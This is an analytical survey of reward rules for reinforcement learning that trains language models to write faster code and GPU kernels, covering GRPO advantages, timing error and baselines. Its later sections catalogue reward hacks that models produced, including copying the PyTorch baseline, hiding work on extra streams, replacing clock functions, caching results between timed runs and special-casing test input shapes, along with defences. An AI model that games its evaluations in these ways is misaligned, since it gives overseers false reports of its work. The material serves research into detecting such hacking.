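- The milestone rule is the one in *CUDA Agent*, which pays 1 for a correct program plus 1 for each of two baseline attempts that it beats by more than 5%. The second, stronger one takes 4 seconds here.
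- The share of the gap is the *RLPF* reward, with its two bonuses. The expert's program here takes 2 seconds.
- The human rank rule pays 1 if the program is among the fastest 30% of human solutions and −1 otherwise. Here, that means 3 seconds or less.

| Running time | Raw ratio | Clipped logarithm | Milestones | Share of the gap | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | −1 |
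| 8 s | 1.25 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.41 | −1 |
| 5 s | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | −1 |
| 2.5 s | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1.26 | 1 |

GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages.

| Running time | Raw ratio | Clipped logarithm | Milestones | Share of the gap | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | −0.64 | −1.02 | −1.60 | −1.43 | −0.82 |
| 8 s | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.27 | −0.80 | −0.82 |
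| 5 s | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.27 | 0.11 | −0.82 |
| 2.5 s | −0.23 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 s | 1.98 | 1.76 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

Under the raw ratio, training makes the program with a fourfold speedup less likely, because its advantage is −0.23. Without the outlier, its advantage would have been 1.65. The outlier's advantage is close to 2, the maximum for any rollout in a group of five, so the raw ratio rewards almost nothing but the outlier. That might be acceptable if the outlier is a real discovery, but not if it is a timing error or a false speedup.

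The other rules all give the fourfold speedup a positive advantage, and the milestone and human rank rules treat it exactly like the twentyfold one. But these two rules also discard real differences in speed. The milestone rule, for example, gives the 8-second and 5-second programs the same reward.

### Milestones against the raw ratio

Dai and colleagues tested their milestones against the raw ratio. They argue that some calculations on a graphics processor can be sped up so much more than others that the ratio mostly reflects which task the model received. They trained Seed1.6, a model with 230 billion parameters, to write and test kernels over up to 150 turns. In the comparison run, the reward for a correct kernel was its speedup over PyTorch's compiled version, and the reward for an incorrect one was −1. The table gives results on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing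 kernels. The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels.

| | Raw ratio | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than the eager version | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than the compiled version | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Speedup over the eager version | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Speedup over the compiled version | 1.25 | 2.11 |

The milestone reward did better even on average speedup, which the raw ratio rewards directly. This is surprising, because the milestone reward doesn't increase when a kernel goes from 6% faster than the compiled version to twice as fast. Perhaps the techniques that reliably reach the threshold, such as merging several operations into one kernel, usually far exceed it.

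The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward's shape, because the raw ratio used only the compiled version as its baseline attempt, while the milestones used both versions. Dai and colleagues also report only one run of each. They trained with PPO, which uses a learned critic where GRPO uses the group average, so the difference in scale between easy and hard tasks remains. GRPO would cancel that difference, but outliers within a group would still be a problem.

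### Taking the logarithm

A logarithm still rewards large speedups, but less than proportionally. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) use the clipped logarithm from the example to train a model that turns ordinary C or PyTorch programs into kernels. Each doubling of speed adds 1 to the reward, up to a speedup of 16. They bound the reward to make training more stable and to keep extreme speedups from dominating it.

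The upper limit of 16 may be too low for C programs, which run on a single processor core before translation. The trained model's average speedup on these was 11, so many kernels must exceed the limit, and those all get the same speed reward however fast they are.

The lower limit creates a different problem, because a wrong kernel can get a higher reward than a correct but slow one. A kernel that fails some tests gets −2 times the share it fails, so failing one test in five gives −0.4. A correct kernel that runs at less than about 70% of the original program's speed gets −0.5. These figures leave out a second reward that Mahmud and colleagues add for features of the code, such as how it accesses memory.

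Their model got 93% of KernelBench tasks correct within five attempts, but they didn't train a version with the raw ratio for comparison. The Meta team compared linear and logarithmic scales for running time on contest problems and found almost no difference.

### The share of the gap to an expert

Jing and colleagues built the *RLPF* reward around the share of the gap because saving a second means something different on every task.

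For a given task, the share is a linear function of the candidate's running time. Under GRPO, if every rollout in a group is correct and has a running time between those of the baseline attempt and the expert, rewarding the share alone therefore gives exactly the same advantages as rewarding the negative of the running time. The expert's time affects the advantages through the cap, the bonuses, and the size of speed gains relative to the rewards for failed programs in the same group.

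The reward for a failed attempt depends on how far it gets: −0.05 if the answer contains no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong result. These rewards resemble those in *CodeRL*, and they let GRPO compare rollouts even when none is correct. This was common at first, because the untrained model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 11% of the test tasks.

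Jing and colleagues trained on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested on 306 others. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the average share over all test tasks, with failures counted as zero.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than the baseline attempt | As fast as the expert | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
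| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 | 24.7 |
| Full reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 38.6 |
| Without the bonus for beating the baseline attempt | 40.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9 | 31.0 | 19.6 | 25.1 |
| Without the ladder for failures | 39.5 | 31.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

The model trained on the full reward solved about as many tasks as the model rewarded only for correctness, but more of its correct programs beat the baseline attempt (85%, compared with 63%).

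The last three rows are hard to believe as measurements of the individual parts. Removing a bonus of 0.10 seems to lower correctness by almost 15 points, yet the run that rewarded only correctness had neither bonus nor ladder and solved 50%. A likely explanation is that many of the test tasks are variants of one another. Ten families supplied 141 of the full model's 167 correct programs. A model that happens not to find the method for three families of 16 tasks each loses 48 tasks, about the size of these drops. Jing and colleagues say that the results can't establish that each part is necessary.

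The target program may not need to come from an expert. When Jing and colleagues instead used correct programs written by GPT-5.4 as the target, the trained model solved 50.3% of the tasks, with an average share of 36.5%. The gains carried over only weakly to another benchmark, where the trained model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the original model's on problems that both solved.

### Why adding running time barely helps

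In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the Meta team tried the obvious way to train for speed, which is to keep the tests and reward correct programs more if they finish sooner. It hardly worked, partly because of the tests. Programmers write contest tests to catch errors, and on the training problems they took an average of 0.088 seconds to run, so delays of a few hundredths of a second on a busy machine can decide which program looks faster.

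The team built a new dataset, DMC-Optim, to fix this:

1. They started with 12,275 problems from DeepMind's Code Contests collection and reran the human solutions to check which were correct.
2. A language model wrote programs that generate new test inputs. The team kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on the output. This added about 430,000 tests of correctness and 350,000 larger tests of speed.
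3. They removed unreliable tests, mislabeled solutions and unsuitable problems, which left 2,723 problems.
4. They kept the 1,302 problems on which correct human solutions differed enough in running time, and set aside 302 of these for testing.

The last step matters because speed can't be rewarded on problems where every reasonable solution takes the same time. With the original tests, at most 3.8% of problems would have qualified.

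The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after 10,000 updates. A program counts in the last three columns only if it is correct and ranks in the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions, respectively.

| Reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% | Fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Running time, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
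| Pass or fail, new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Running time, new tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Running time on a logarithmic scale, new tests | 42.5 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Human rank, new tests | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |

With the original tests, rewarding speed added less than one point in the "fastest 50%" column. With the new tests, it added 1.1 points over a pass-or-fail reward and lowered correctness by 3.8 points, so better tests were necessary but not sufficient.

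The reward in the last row ranks the program's running time against those of the human solutions on each test, then averages the ranks. A program earns 1 if it is correct and its average rank is in the top 30%, and −1 otherwise. Ranking each test separately prevents one long test from deciding the result. If a program saves half a second on a 10-second test and loses half a second on a 0.1-second test, its total time doesn't change, but its average rank probably gets much worse.

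This reward raised the share in the fastest half from 18.0% to 31.3%. For CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, the share rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, while correctness stayed at about 70%. A pass-or-fail reward with the new tests reached 20.6% and 35.6%, so part of each gain came from the tests. The remaining gains of 11 and 15 points are far larger than the variation between training runs, which the team estimated from repeated runs at about ±1.4 points.

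The claim that correctness doesn't suffer has weaker support. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the human rank reward gave 55.7% correct programs, slightly more than the original tests with pass or fail (54.8%) but less than the new tests with pass or fail (60.0%). On LiveCodeBench, correctness fell from 44.2% to 40.6% for the small Qwen model and from 56.4% to 53.9% for CWM. The team attributes this partly to the test having no time limits, so faster programs get no credit. CWM's typical correct program on LiveCodeBench was faster than the pass-or-fail model's on 83% of the problems where the two differed.

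### Combining correctness and speed

The Meta team also varied how the reward combines the two goals. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model with speed measured by human rank.

| Combination | Correct | Fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if correct and in the top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| Separate steps for correct and for top 30% | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| Correct programs earn more the higher they rank | 47.6 | 24.3 |
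| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8 | 25.4 |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Speed alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the correctness and speed parts together lowered the model's correctness by about 10 points, since fast but wrong programs then get some reward. When speed alone was rewarded, the model stopped solving anything, presumably because a program that skips the work is the fastest of all. The larger CWM model lost only 2 points of correctness with the sum compared with the first rule, so a stronger model may be less prone to producing fast but wrong programs.

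A threshold also beat a reward that rises smoothly with rank. The team attributes this to the threshold filtering out small timing errors before they reach the gradient. But the size of the speed reward matters too. When the team reserved less of the reward's range for speed, the smooth version fell further, to 21.4%.

The first rule works surprisingly well, given that it rewards a correct but slow program no more than a wrong one. Suppose a model can either write a correct program as slow as the baseline attempt or try for a twentyfold speedup that produces a wrong answer if it fails. Under this rule, any chance of success makes the speedup worth trying. The *RLPF* reward gives a slow correct program 0.15, only 0.05 more than a wrong answer, and gives 1.26 for matching the expert, so the speedup is worth trying if it succeeds more than about 4% of the time. That threshold is about 10% for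 the raw ratio with −1 for a wrong kernel, and 50% for the milestones in *CUDA Agent*. None of these experiments suggests that the rules with lower thresholds ruined correctness. Most of the fast programs the models found were probably not such risky attempts.

The Meta team criticizes *Afterburner* for using a sum. On the 300 test problems, the number of programs slower than every human solution rose from 1 to 22 after training (0.33% to 7.33%), while the number faster than every human solution rose from 2 to 24. Du and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and attribute it to the model exploring more widely.

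The trained model solved 185 problems, up from 84 before training, and some of the slow programs may be solutions to problems it used to fail. That can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 182 of the same problems, and only 2 of its programs were slower than every human solution.

The shape of the efficiency reward may contribute. Du and colleagues apply the tanh function, which levels off at 1 and −1, to the fraction of running time saved. Halving the time scores 0.46, and a twentyfold speedup scores 0.74. A program that takes three times as long scores −0.96, and one that takes ten times as long scores only slightly lower, so further slowdown adds almost no penalty. The formula also rewards wrong programs for speed. If the correctness and efficiency parts had equal weight, a wrong rewrite of a failing program that finished almost instantly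 would score 0.26, while a correct rewrite that took three times as long would score 0.04.

### What timing errors do to the update

Every timing contains some error, and its effect on training depends on the reward rule and on how often the trainer times the baseline attempt.

Let b be the baseline attempt's true running time and tᵢ the measured time of rollout i. If the trainer times the baseline attempt once per group, with an error e, the difference rule gives

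rᵢ = (b + e) − tᵢ

The error shifts every reward in the group equally, so it cancels when GRPO or RLOO compares the rollouts. It also cancels with the logarithm of the speedup, log(b + e) − log tᵢ, as long as no rollout reaches the limits. With the raw ratio, the error multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels but RLOO doesn't.

If the trainer times the baseline attempt again for each rollout, every reward contains its own error eᵢ. The RLOO advantage then includes eᵢ minus the average of the other errors. If the errors are independent with variance v, this adds

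v · (1 + 1/(N − 1))

to the variance of the advantage, or 1.07v in a group of 16. The candidates' own timing errors already contribute a term of the same form. If both kinds of error are equally large, timing the baseline attempt anew each time doubles the noise. The average direction of the update stays the same, because the errors don't depend on the program. Repeated timings are still useful if the trainer averages them and uses that one average for the whole group.

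When the reward depends on a threshold, an error in timing the baseline attempt can change which programs earn it, even if the error is the same for every rollout in the group. Suppose the baseline attempt takes 10 seconds and a candidate must be more than 5% faster, so the threshold is 9.5 seconds. If the machine is busy and the trainer measures the baseline at 11 seconds, the threshold rises to 10.45, and a copy of the baseline attempt counts as an improvement. If the trainer measures 9 seconds, the threshold falls to 8.55, and a program that is actually 10% faster earns nothing extra. Comparing the rollouts with one another doesn't correct the error, because they are all held to the same wrong threshold.

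Errors in timing the candidates also matter. Suppose all 16 rollouts are exactly as fast as the baseline attempt, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 3%. With a 5% margin, each rollout has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and there is about a 54% chance that at least one passes. If exactly one passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. With no margin, about half of the rollouts would pass.

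The *RLPF* bonus for beating the baseline attempt has no margin, and Jing and colleagues timed each program only once during training. In one family of 19 test tasks, the trained model beat the baseline attempt on 18 but closed only about 1% of the gap on average. On one of these tasks, its program was just 1% faster. During training, a program like that earns the full bonus of 0.16 if its single timing happens to come out faster than the baseline's, whereas it would earn no bonus with the margin used in *CUDA Agent*.

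### How large the errors are

Timing errors range from negligible to larger than any plausible gain. When the Meta team reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, the programs' average rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points. No simple correction could recover the true times from these measurements. On a separate service that isolates each program, the rank moved by only about 3 points between measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* also cites an earlier dataset, PIE, in which timing identical code twice could produce an apparent speedup of 1.91×.

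Even the isolated service ran faster on some days than on others. The team had timed the human solutions in advance, so this variation was similar to an error in timing the baseline attempt. They corrected for it by rerunning some of those solutions and adjusting the stored times with a linear formula. The correlation between the stored and fresh rankings rose from 0.54 to 0.96.

Other teams repeat their measurements. Mahmud and colleagues run each kernel five times and subtract a penalty for variation between the runs. Dai and colleagues give each measurement exclusive use of a graphics processor, run the kernel a few times before timing starts, and average several timings.

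### Changes to GRPO

Speed rewards are also sparser than pass or fail. Early in training, 40–50% of the groups in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* could be silent, usually because no rollout was both correct and fast enough. The team made five changes to GRPO:

- They sampled more rollouts per problem, so that fewer groups were silent and the group average was more accurate.
- They used larger batches. This raised the share of correct programs by 10–25% in relative terms and the share in the fastest 30% by up to 60%.
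- They stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise, a single timing error in a group of equally fast programs would receive a very large advantage, as in the example with 16 copies.
- They weighted the group average by the length of each rollout, and divided the loss by a fixed length instead of each rollout's own. The usual method penalizes a long wrong answer too little per token.
- They discarded rollouts more than 30 updates old, because the timing service might have been faster or slower when it scored them.

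The team tuned these settings for the speed rewards and did not rerun every reward with ordinary GRPO, so it is hard to say how much the human rank reward would gain without those settings.

For a strong model, a speed reward can reduce the number of groups that give no learning signal, because it can assign different rewards to rollouts that all pass. With CWM, the share of batches that the team had to skip fell by 10%.

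### Ranking the rollouts against one another

Human solutions and expert programs aren't always available. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduce RiVER, which instead ranks the rollouts in a group against one another. It uses problems from AtCoder's heuristic contests, where nobody knows the best answer and programs are scored on the quality of the solutions they find. One problem asks for 300 moving points to be joined into ten clusters as efficiently as possible. These scores raise the same difficulty as running times, because their scale varies from one test to the next.

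RiVER runs all 16 rollouts on the same ten hidden tests and ranks them on each test. The best program earns 1, an invalid one earns −1, and the rest earn between 0.5 and −0.5 according to rank. RiVER uses each program's average reward over the tests directly as its advantage. On a single test, the five programs in the speed example would earn 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, from fastest to slowest. The outlier still earns the most, but its lead over the others is the same whether its speedup is 5 or 500.

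Lin and colleagues give the winner extra weight because several rollouts in a group can use nearly the same method. If one rollout finds an excellent method and ten others use minor variations of a mediocre one, the ten together can receive more positive advantage than the single best rollout. GRPO would then reinforce the mediocre method more strongly.

They trained two models on 12 of these problems and checked whether the training also helped on ordinary problems with pass-or-fail tests. The contest rating in the table comes from a separate set of heuristic problems. The other columns give the percentage of problems solved on two versions of LiveCodeBench and from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO).

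| Model and reward | Contest rating | LiveCodeBench 5 | LiveCodeBench 6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 845 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Raw scores | 903 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
| Scores rescaled on each test | 935 | 55.7 | 49.3 | 39.6 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 56.7 | 49.1 | 39.7 |
| RiVER | 987 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 43.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, no further training | 805 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
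| Raw scores | 886 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| Scores rescaled on each test | 929 | 53.5 | 47.4 | 33.1 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 931 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 31.9 |
| RiVER | 962 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 34.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only gains from training on calibrated scores, not raw ones, transfer to pass-or-fail problems. For Qwen, raw scores brought no real gain, while RiVER's calibrated scores added 2 to 3 points on each benchmark. But for GLM, raw scores added 4.1 points on the older LiveCodeBench, only 1.4 fewer than RiVER.

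Calibration alone doesn't explain the difference either. Rescaled scores and evenly spaced ranks both remove the problem of scale and raised the contest rating well above that achieved with raw scores, but neither helped Qwen on ordinary problems. The extra weight for the winner seems to matter, although a rule that rewarded only the winner didn't transfer reliably. The benchmark figures average three evaluation runs, and Lin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of 1 or 2 points could be chance. They also didn't train a model on ordinary problems with pass-or-fail rewards, so it's unclear whether that would have achieved more with the same computing time.

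## How can a program beat the baseline attempt without being better?

A program can score well against a baseline attempt without being any good if the baseline is needlessly slow, or if the program calls the baseline to do the work or corrupts the measurement.

Of these problems, only a slow baseline attempt is specific to rewards that compare programs. Copying a correct baseline attempt also earns the full reward under pass-or-fail scoring, because the copy passes every test, whereas a reward based only on the difference from the baseline would give it nothing. Programs can fool a correctness test under both pass-or-fail and comparison rewards. False speedups can only earn reward when programs are timed, so a pass-or-fail reward that ignores speed avoids them, but a reward for running time is vulnerable even without a baseline attempt.

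### Slow baseline attempts

Suppose a PyTorch program takes 20 milliseconds in eager mode and 1.6 milliseconds after the compiler optimises it. A candidate that takes 2 milliseconds is ten times as fast as the eager version but only 0.8 times as fast as the compiled version.

The effect on training depends on the reward rule. The table shows GRPO advantages for four correct candidates. Under the ratio rule, the reward is the speedup. Under the threshold rule, the reward is 1 if the candidate's running time is more than 5% shorter than the baseline attempt's, and 0 otherwise.

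| Running time | Speedup over eager | Speedup over compiled | Ratio, either version | Threshold, eager | Threshold, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 ms | 13.3 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 2 ms | 10 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 ms | 5 | 0.4 | −0.50 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 20 ms | 1 | 0.08 | −1.35 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Under the threshold rule, the stronger baseline attempt reverses the sign of the 2-millisecond program's advantage. Under the ratio rule, GRPO cancels out the baseline attempt's time, so a stronger baseline corrects the reported results but leaves the advantages unchanged.

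Correcting the comparison can change the results substantially. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, note that KernelBench times PyTorch with a standard acceleration switched off. One line of code turns it on, and matrix multiplications then run on the processor's Tensor Cores, which are built for them, with negligible loss of accuracy. They tested seven models in May 2026, keeping the fastest correct program out of five for each problem. With the acceleration on and stricter correctness tests, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On problems that chain several operations, the acceleration alone lowered its average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. The comparison still favored the models, because the baseline attempt ran in eager mode.

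The models could beat a well-tuned baseline attempt in other conditions. On the same chained problems, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speedup in a lower-precision number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default.

Sometimes the gain is real but mostly reflects how wasteful the baseline attempt was. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 64-fold speedup on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The baseline attempt performs a full matrix multiplication, although scaling each row is enough. Three KernelBench problems are an extreme case because their answer is always zero. A program that returns zeros immediately can show a 30- to 200-fold speedup, and tests can't rule it out because its output is right for every input. Zhang and colleagues dropped these problems, and Dai and colleagues removed tasks with constant outputs from their training data.

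An expert's program can be a poor target too. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the official expert patches for 740 repository tasks on four types of cloud machine. In the SWE-Perf benchmark, the median patch shortened the running time by only 0.03%, and just 48 of the 140 patches beat the original code in every rerun. In the SWE-fficiency benchmark, 470 of 498 did. A reward for closing the gap to the expert, like the one in *RLPF*, would make little sense on most SWE-Perf tasks, because the gap is so small that timing noise could give unchanged code the full reward.

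### Copying the baseline attempt

Under the reward that Baronio and colleagues use, a copy of the PyTorch program earns 1.3 (0.3 for being correct plus a speedup of 1.0), while a genuine kernel that runs half as fast earns 0.8. Copying was therefore a good way for a weak model to earn reward. Before training, even the best of 128 kernels beat PyTorch on only 23% of their test tasks.

Their model writes 16 sequences of four kernels for each task and receives the test results and speedup after each kernel. A kernel's reward is its own score plus 0.4 times the next one's, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If the four kernels fail, run at half speed, fail, and reach a speedup of 1.2, their scores are 0, 0.8, 0 and 1.5, and their rewards are 0.42, 1.04, 0.60 and 1.50. The failed first kernel gets some credit for leading to better ones. The sum never subtracts a score, so it doesn't give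 the model an incentive to start badly, as some rewards for revision do. But it raises the reward for copying, because a model that submits the copy four times gets a reward of 2.11 for the first one.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied existing code. Some of its programs called the PyTorch operation directly. Others defined the new program as an empty extension of the old one, and others wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Baronio and colleagues explain that when the model can't write a working kernel, only the copies receive any reward, and GRPO's normalization then reinforces them strongly.

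Giving copies a smaller reward wouldn't solve this, because a lone copy among 15 failures gets the maximum advantage of 3.87 whether its reward is 1.3 or 0.01. Its reward has to equal a failure's. Baronio and colleagues therefore give 0 to any program that uses PyTorch's ready-made operations or contains the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass" (the keyword for an empty block). They also switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could write enough genuine kernels to learn from. Even that model sometimes rewrote only the steps of a task that need little computation and left the most demanding one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch, so the ban covers all of PyTorch's ready-made operations.

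These rules are crude, since legitimate code can contain "try" and "pass", and a search for forbidden words can't show whether a kernel does anything useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that appeared during reinforcement learning. They include a kernel that returns its input unchanged, a kernel whose output the program ignores, and an "optimised" branch that never runs, so the program always uses the original operation. The paper counters these tricks by tracing which parts of the code can run and having a language model judge the rest.

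With the rules in place, training raised the share of test tasks that Baronio and colleagues' model solved from 56% to 82%, and its average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures take the best of 128 kernels per task, from 16 sequences of eight, and count unsolved tasks as a speedup of zero. A model trained on single kernels solved just as many tasks but reached a speedup of only 0.85, so the multi-turn reward seems to have helped with speed. An average sequence of eight kernels from the multi-turn model reached only 0.40. The baseline attempt was PyTorch in eager mode, so a speedup of 1.10 doesn't mean the kernels would beat compiled code.

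### False speedups

Li and colleagues train a model by showing it earlier programs with their speedups, asking it to analyse why some are faster, and rewarding it for the speedup of the program it then writes. In their first runs, the overall speedup of 18x was false.

A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once. KernelBench timed only the main stream. Of the 250 generated programs, 82 moved work to additional streams, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. The computation was no faster than before. Li and colleagues discovered the loophole during these initial runs and warn that such hacks often take careful human inspection to find. They missed at least one other hack, which users on GitHub noticed, in which programs returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped.

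Telling the model not to exploit the clock was not enough, so they changed the evaluation:

- The clock waits for every stream to finish.
- The output must be an ordinary block of numbers that already exists in memory when the clock stops.
- A second model inspects the code after any sharp jump in reward, with the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks to guide it.
- If a speedup exceeds 3, or twice the previous best, they measure it again on another processor of the same type and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%.
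- They limit each standardised reward to between −1.5 and 1.5.

The changes to the clock and the output check close the two loopholes. The other measures are weaker. Timing the program on a second processor exposes a random timing error, but it won't catch a program that hides its work, because the same trick will work there too. The limit reduces the advantage of a single false speedup in a group of 16 from 3.87 to 1.5, but that is still positive, so training still makes the hack more likely.

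Li and colleagues then compared their programs with stronger baseline attempts. One kind used CUDA Graphs, which record a series of operations so that the processor can launch them together. KernelBench had no such versions, so the team had Claude 4 write them, with up to ten tries per task, and released them publicly.

| Baseline attempt | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Tasks more than 1% faster |
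|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 |
| Compiled | 2.77 | 1.72 | 203 of 250 |
| CUDA Graph | 2.81 | 1.20 | 147 of 229 |

The means hardly differ because a few huge speedups dominate them. The median and the last column show more modest results, especially against CUDA Graphs. The median is also higher against the compiled versions than against the eager ones, which is possible only if the compiler slowed some tasks down. No single kind of baseline attempt is fastest on every task, so a trainer should use the fastest available version of each task as the baseline.

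Dai and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 tasks. Even if the speedups are real for those tasks, they may be little evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

### How common the hacks are

The best count for kernels comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which ran optimisation agents on 235 problems and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as hacks. The most common hack, at 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Another 3.3% replaced the functions that read the clock, 2.5% hid work on other streams, and 1.6% stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing. These figures count only the hacks that the checks caught. Whether lower precision counts as a hack is also a matter of degree, since the benchmark's rules allow it in some cases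 if the result stays accurate enough.

In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.1 make repeated attempts to speed up code on 100 repository tasks, with running time as its only feedback. The agent appeared to match the human expert on 62% of the tasks, but 18 of its successful patches were hacks. Most of these hacks (14) kept results or other data from one run to the next. The test script ran the same work many times and averaged the timings, so a patch could do the calculation once and reuse the answer.

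When Deng and colleagues timed only the first run, the number of hacks fell from 18 to 3. The agent matched the expert without hacking on 46% of tasks, up from 44%. The benchmark's own detector had missed this kind of hack because it checked for code that behaves differently when it is being timed, and these patches behaved the same way throughout.

Zhang and colleagues looked for hacks that survive better checks. After their corrections, 453 programs still appeared faster than PyTorch, and they had two language models judge the code of each. Both models flagged the same 6 programs, and the researchers concluded that 4 of these were real hacks, less than 1% of the 453. That is probably an underestimate, because one model flagged 8 more that the other did not, and the researchers describe these as incorrect simplifications whose errors were too small for the tests to detect.

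Even the 4 are open to argument. One program computes the running product of a long row of numbers and stops when it reaches zero. Both judges called this a hack, but once the product is zero it stays zero, so the answer is right for any finite inputs. The size of the speedup does depend on the test, because the test numbers lie between 0 and 1 and their product soon becomes too small for the computer to represent and is rounded to zero. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which audited extreme speedups on its own tasks, concludes that specialization and exploitation have to be distinguished case by case, because tuning code for one fixed workload can be sound engineering.

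### Which defences work

A correctness gate gives no speed reward to a wrong program, but it can miss an error that the test inputs don't expose. In one KernelBench task, the program must replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged, but all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns the input unchanged if it has the same dimensions as the test inputs, which gave a 374x speedup. For any other dimensions, the program runs a proper kernel.

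Testing with new dimensions would therefore have missed the hack. Zhang and colleagues keep the dimensions and change the values, multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs caught the most failures. The number of inputs matters less than their variety. Dai and colleagues check each kernel on 5 random inputs and Li and colleagues on 1,000, but neither check would expose this program if every value were positive. Keeping the dimensions fixed also allows legitimate tuning, since kernels are often fast because they are written for an exact data size.

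New tasks can test whether a program's speedup carries over, as well as whether its answers are correct. *SpecBench* (2026) counts an optimisation as a hack if it improves the score on the public task but not on a private, more complex use of the same code. This catches tricks that nobody anticipated, but it would also count legitimate tuning as a hack if the tuning helps only on the public task.

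The candidate program must not be able to tamper with the timing. Dai and colleagues use file permissions to stop their agent from editing the test and timing scripts. They also block calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions while the kernel runs, which is harder to evade than a search for forbidden words, and they give the agent no web search. They wait for the processor to finish before they stop the clock. But file permissions don't stop a running program from replacing a timing function in memory. Lin and colleagues check for that by comparing the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run. They also move the inputs to new addresses every time, so a program can't use an address to recognise an input it has already processed.

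A more thorough solution is to separate the program completely from the code that measures it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model, then measures the whole system's response time and accuracy from separate processes. *CANN Bench* (2026) also guards against copying by giving a kernel credit for speed only if the evaluator can observe that kernel doing the work.

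The baseline attempt can leak the answer when it shares memory with the candidate. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the PyTorch baseline just before the candidate. The candidate's output could then be placed in the same memory, which still held the correct result, so a kernel that calculated only part of the answer passed. Running the candidate first fixed this.

Reviewing implausible gains takes little effort, but it catches only large false speedups. Reviewing only speedups above 3, for example, would miss a false speedup of 1.5, which is enough to earn the top reward under most threshold rules. Lin and colleagues use a less arbitrary criterion. For each problem, they estimate the shortest time the hardware would need, based on the number of calculations, the amount of data to move and the processor's peak speeds. They audit any kernel that appears to beat this limit. Such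 a kernel may still be legitimate, because the estimate ignores the values in the data and can miss shortcuts like the one for diagonal matrices.

The same hardware limit provides an absolute measure to report beside the speedup. Across the workloads in *SOL-ExecBench*, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from that limit (0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

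Lin and colleagues combine the limit with a baseline attempt in one score:

score = (baseline attempt's time − limit) / [(candidate's time − limit) + (baseline attempt's time − limit)]

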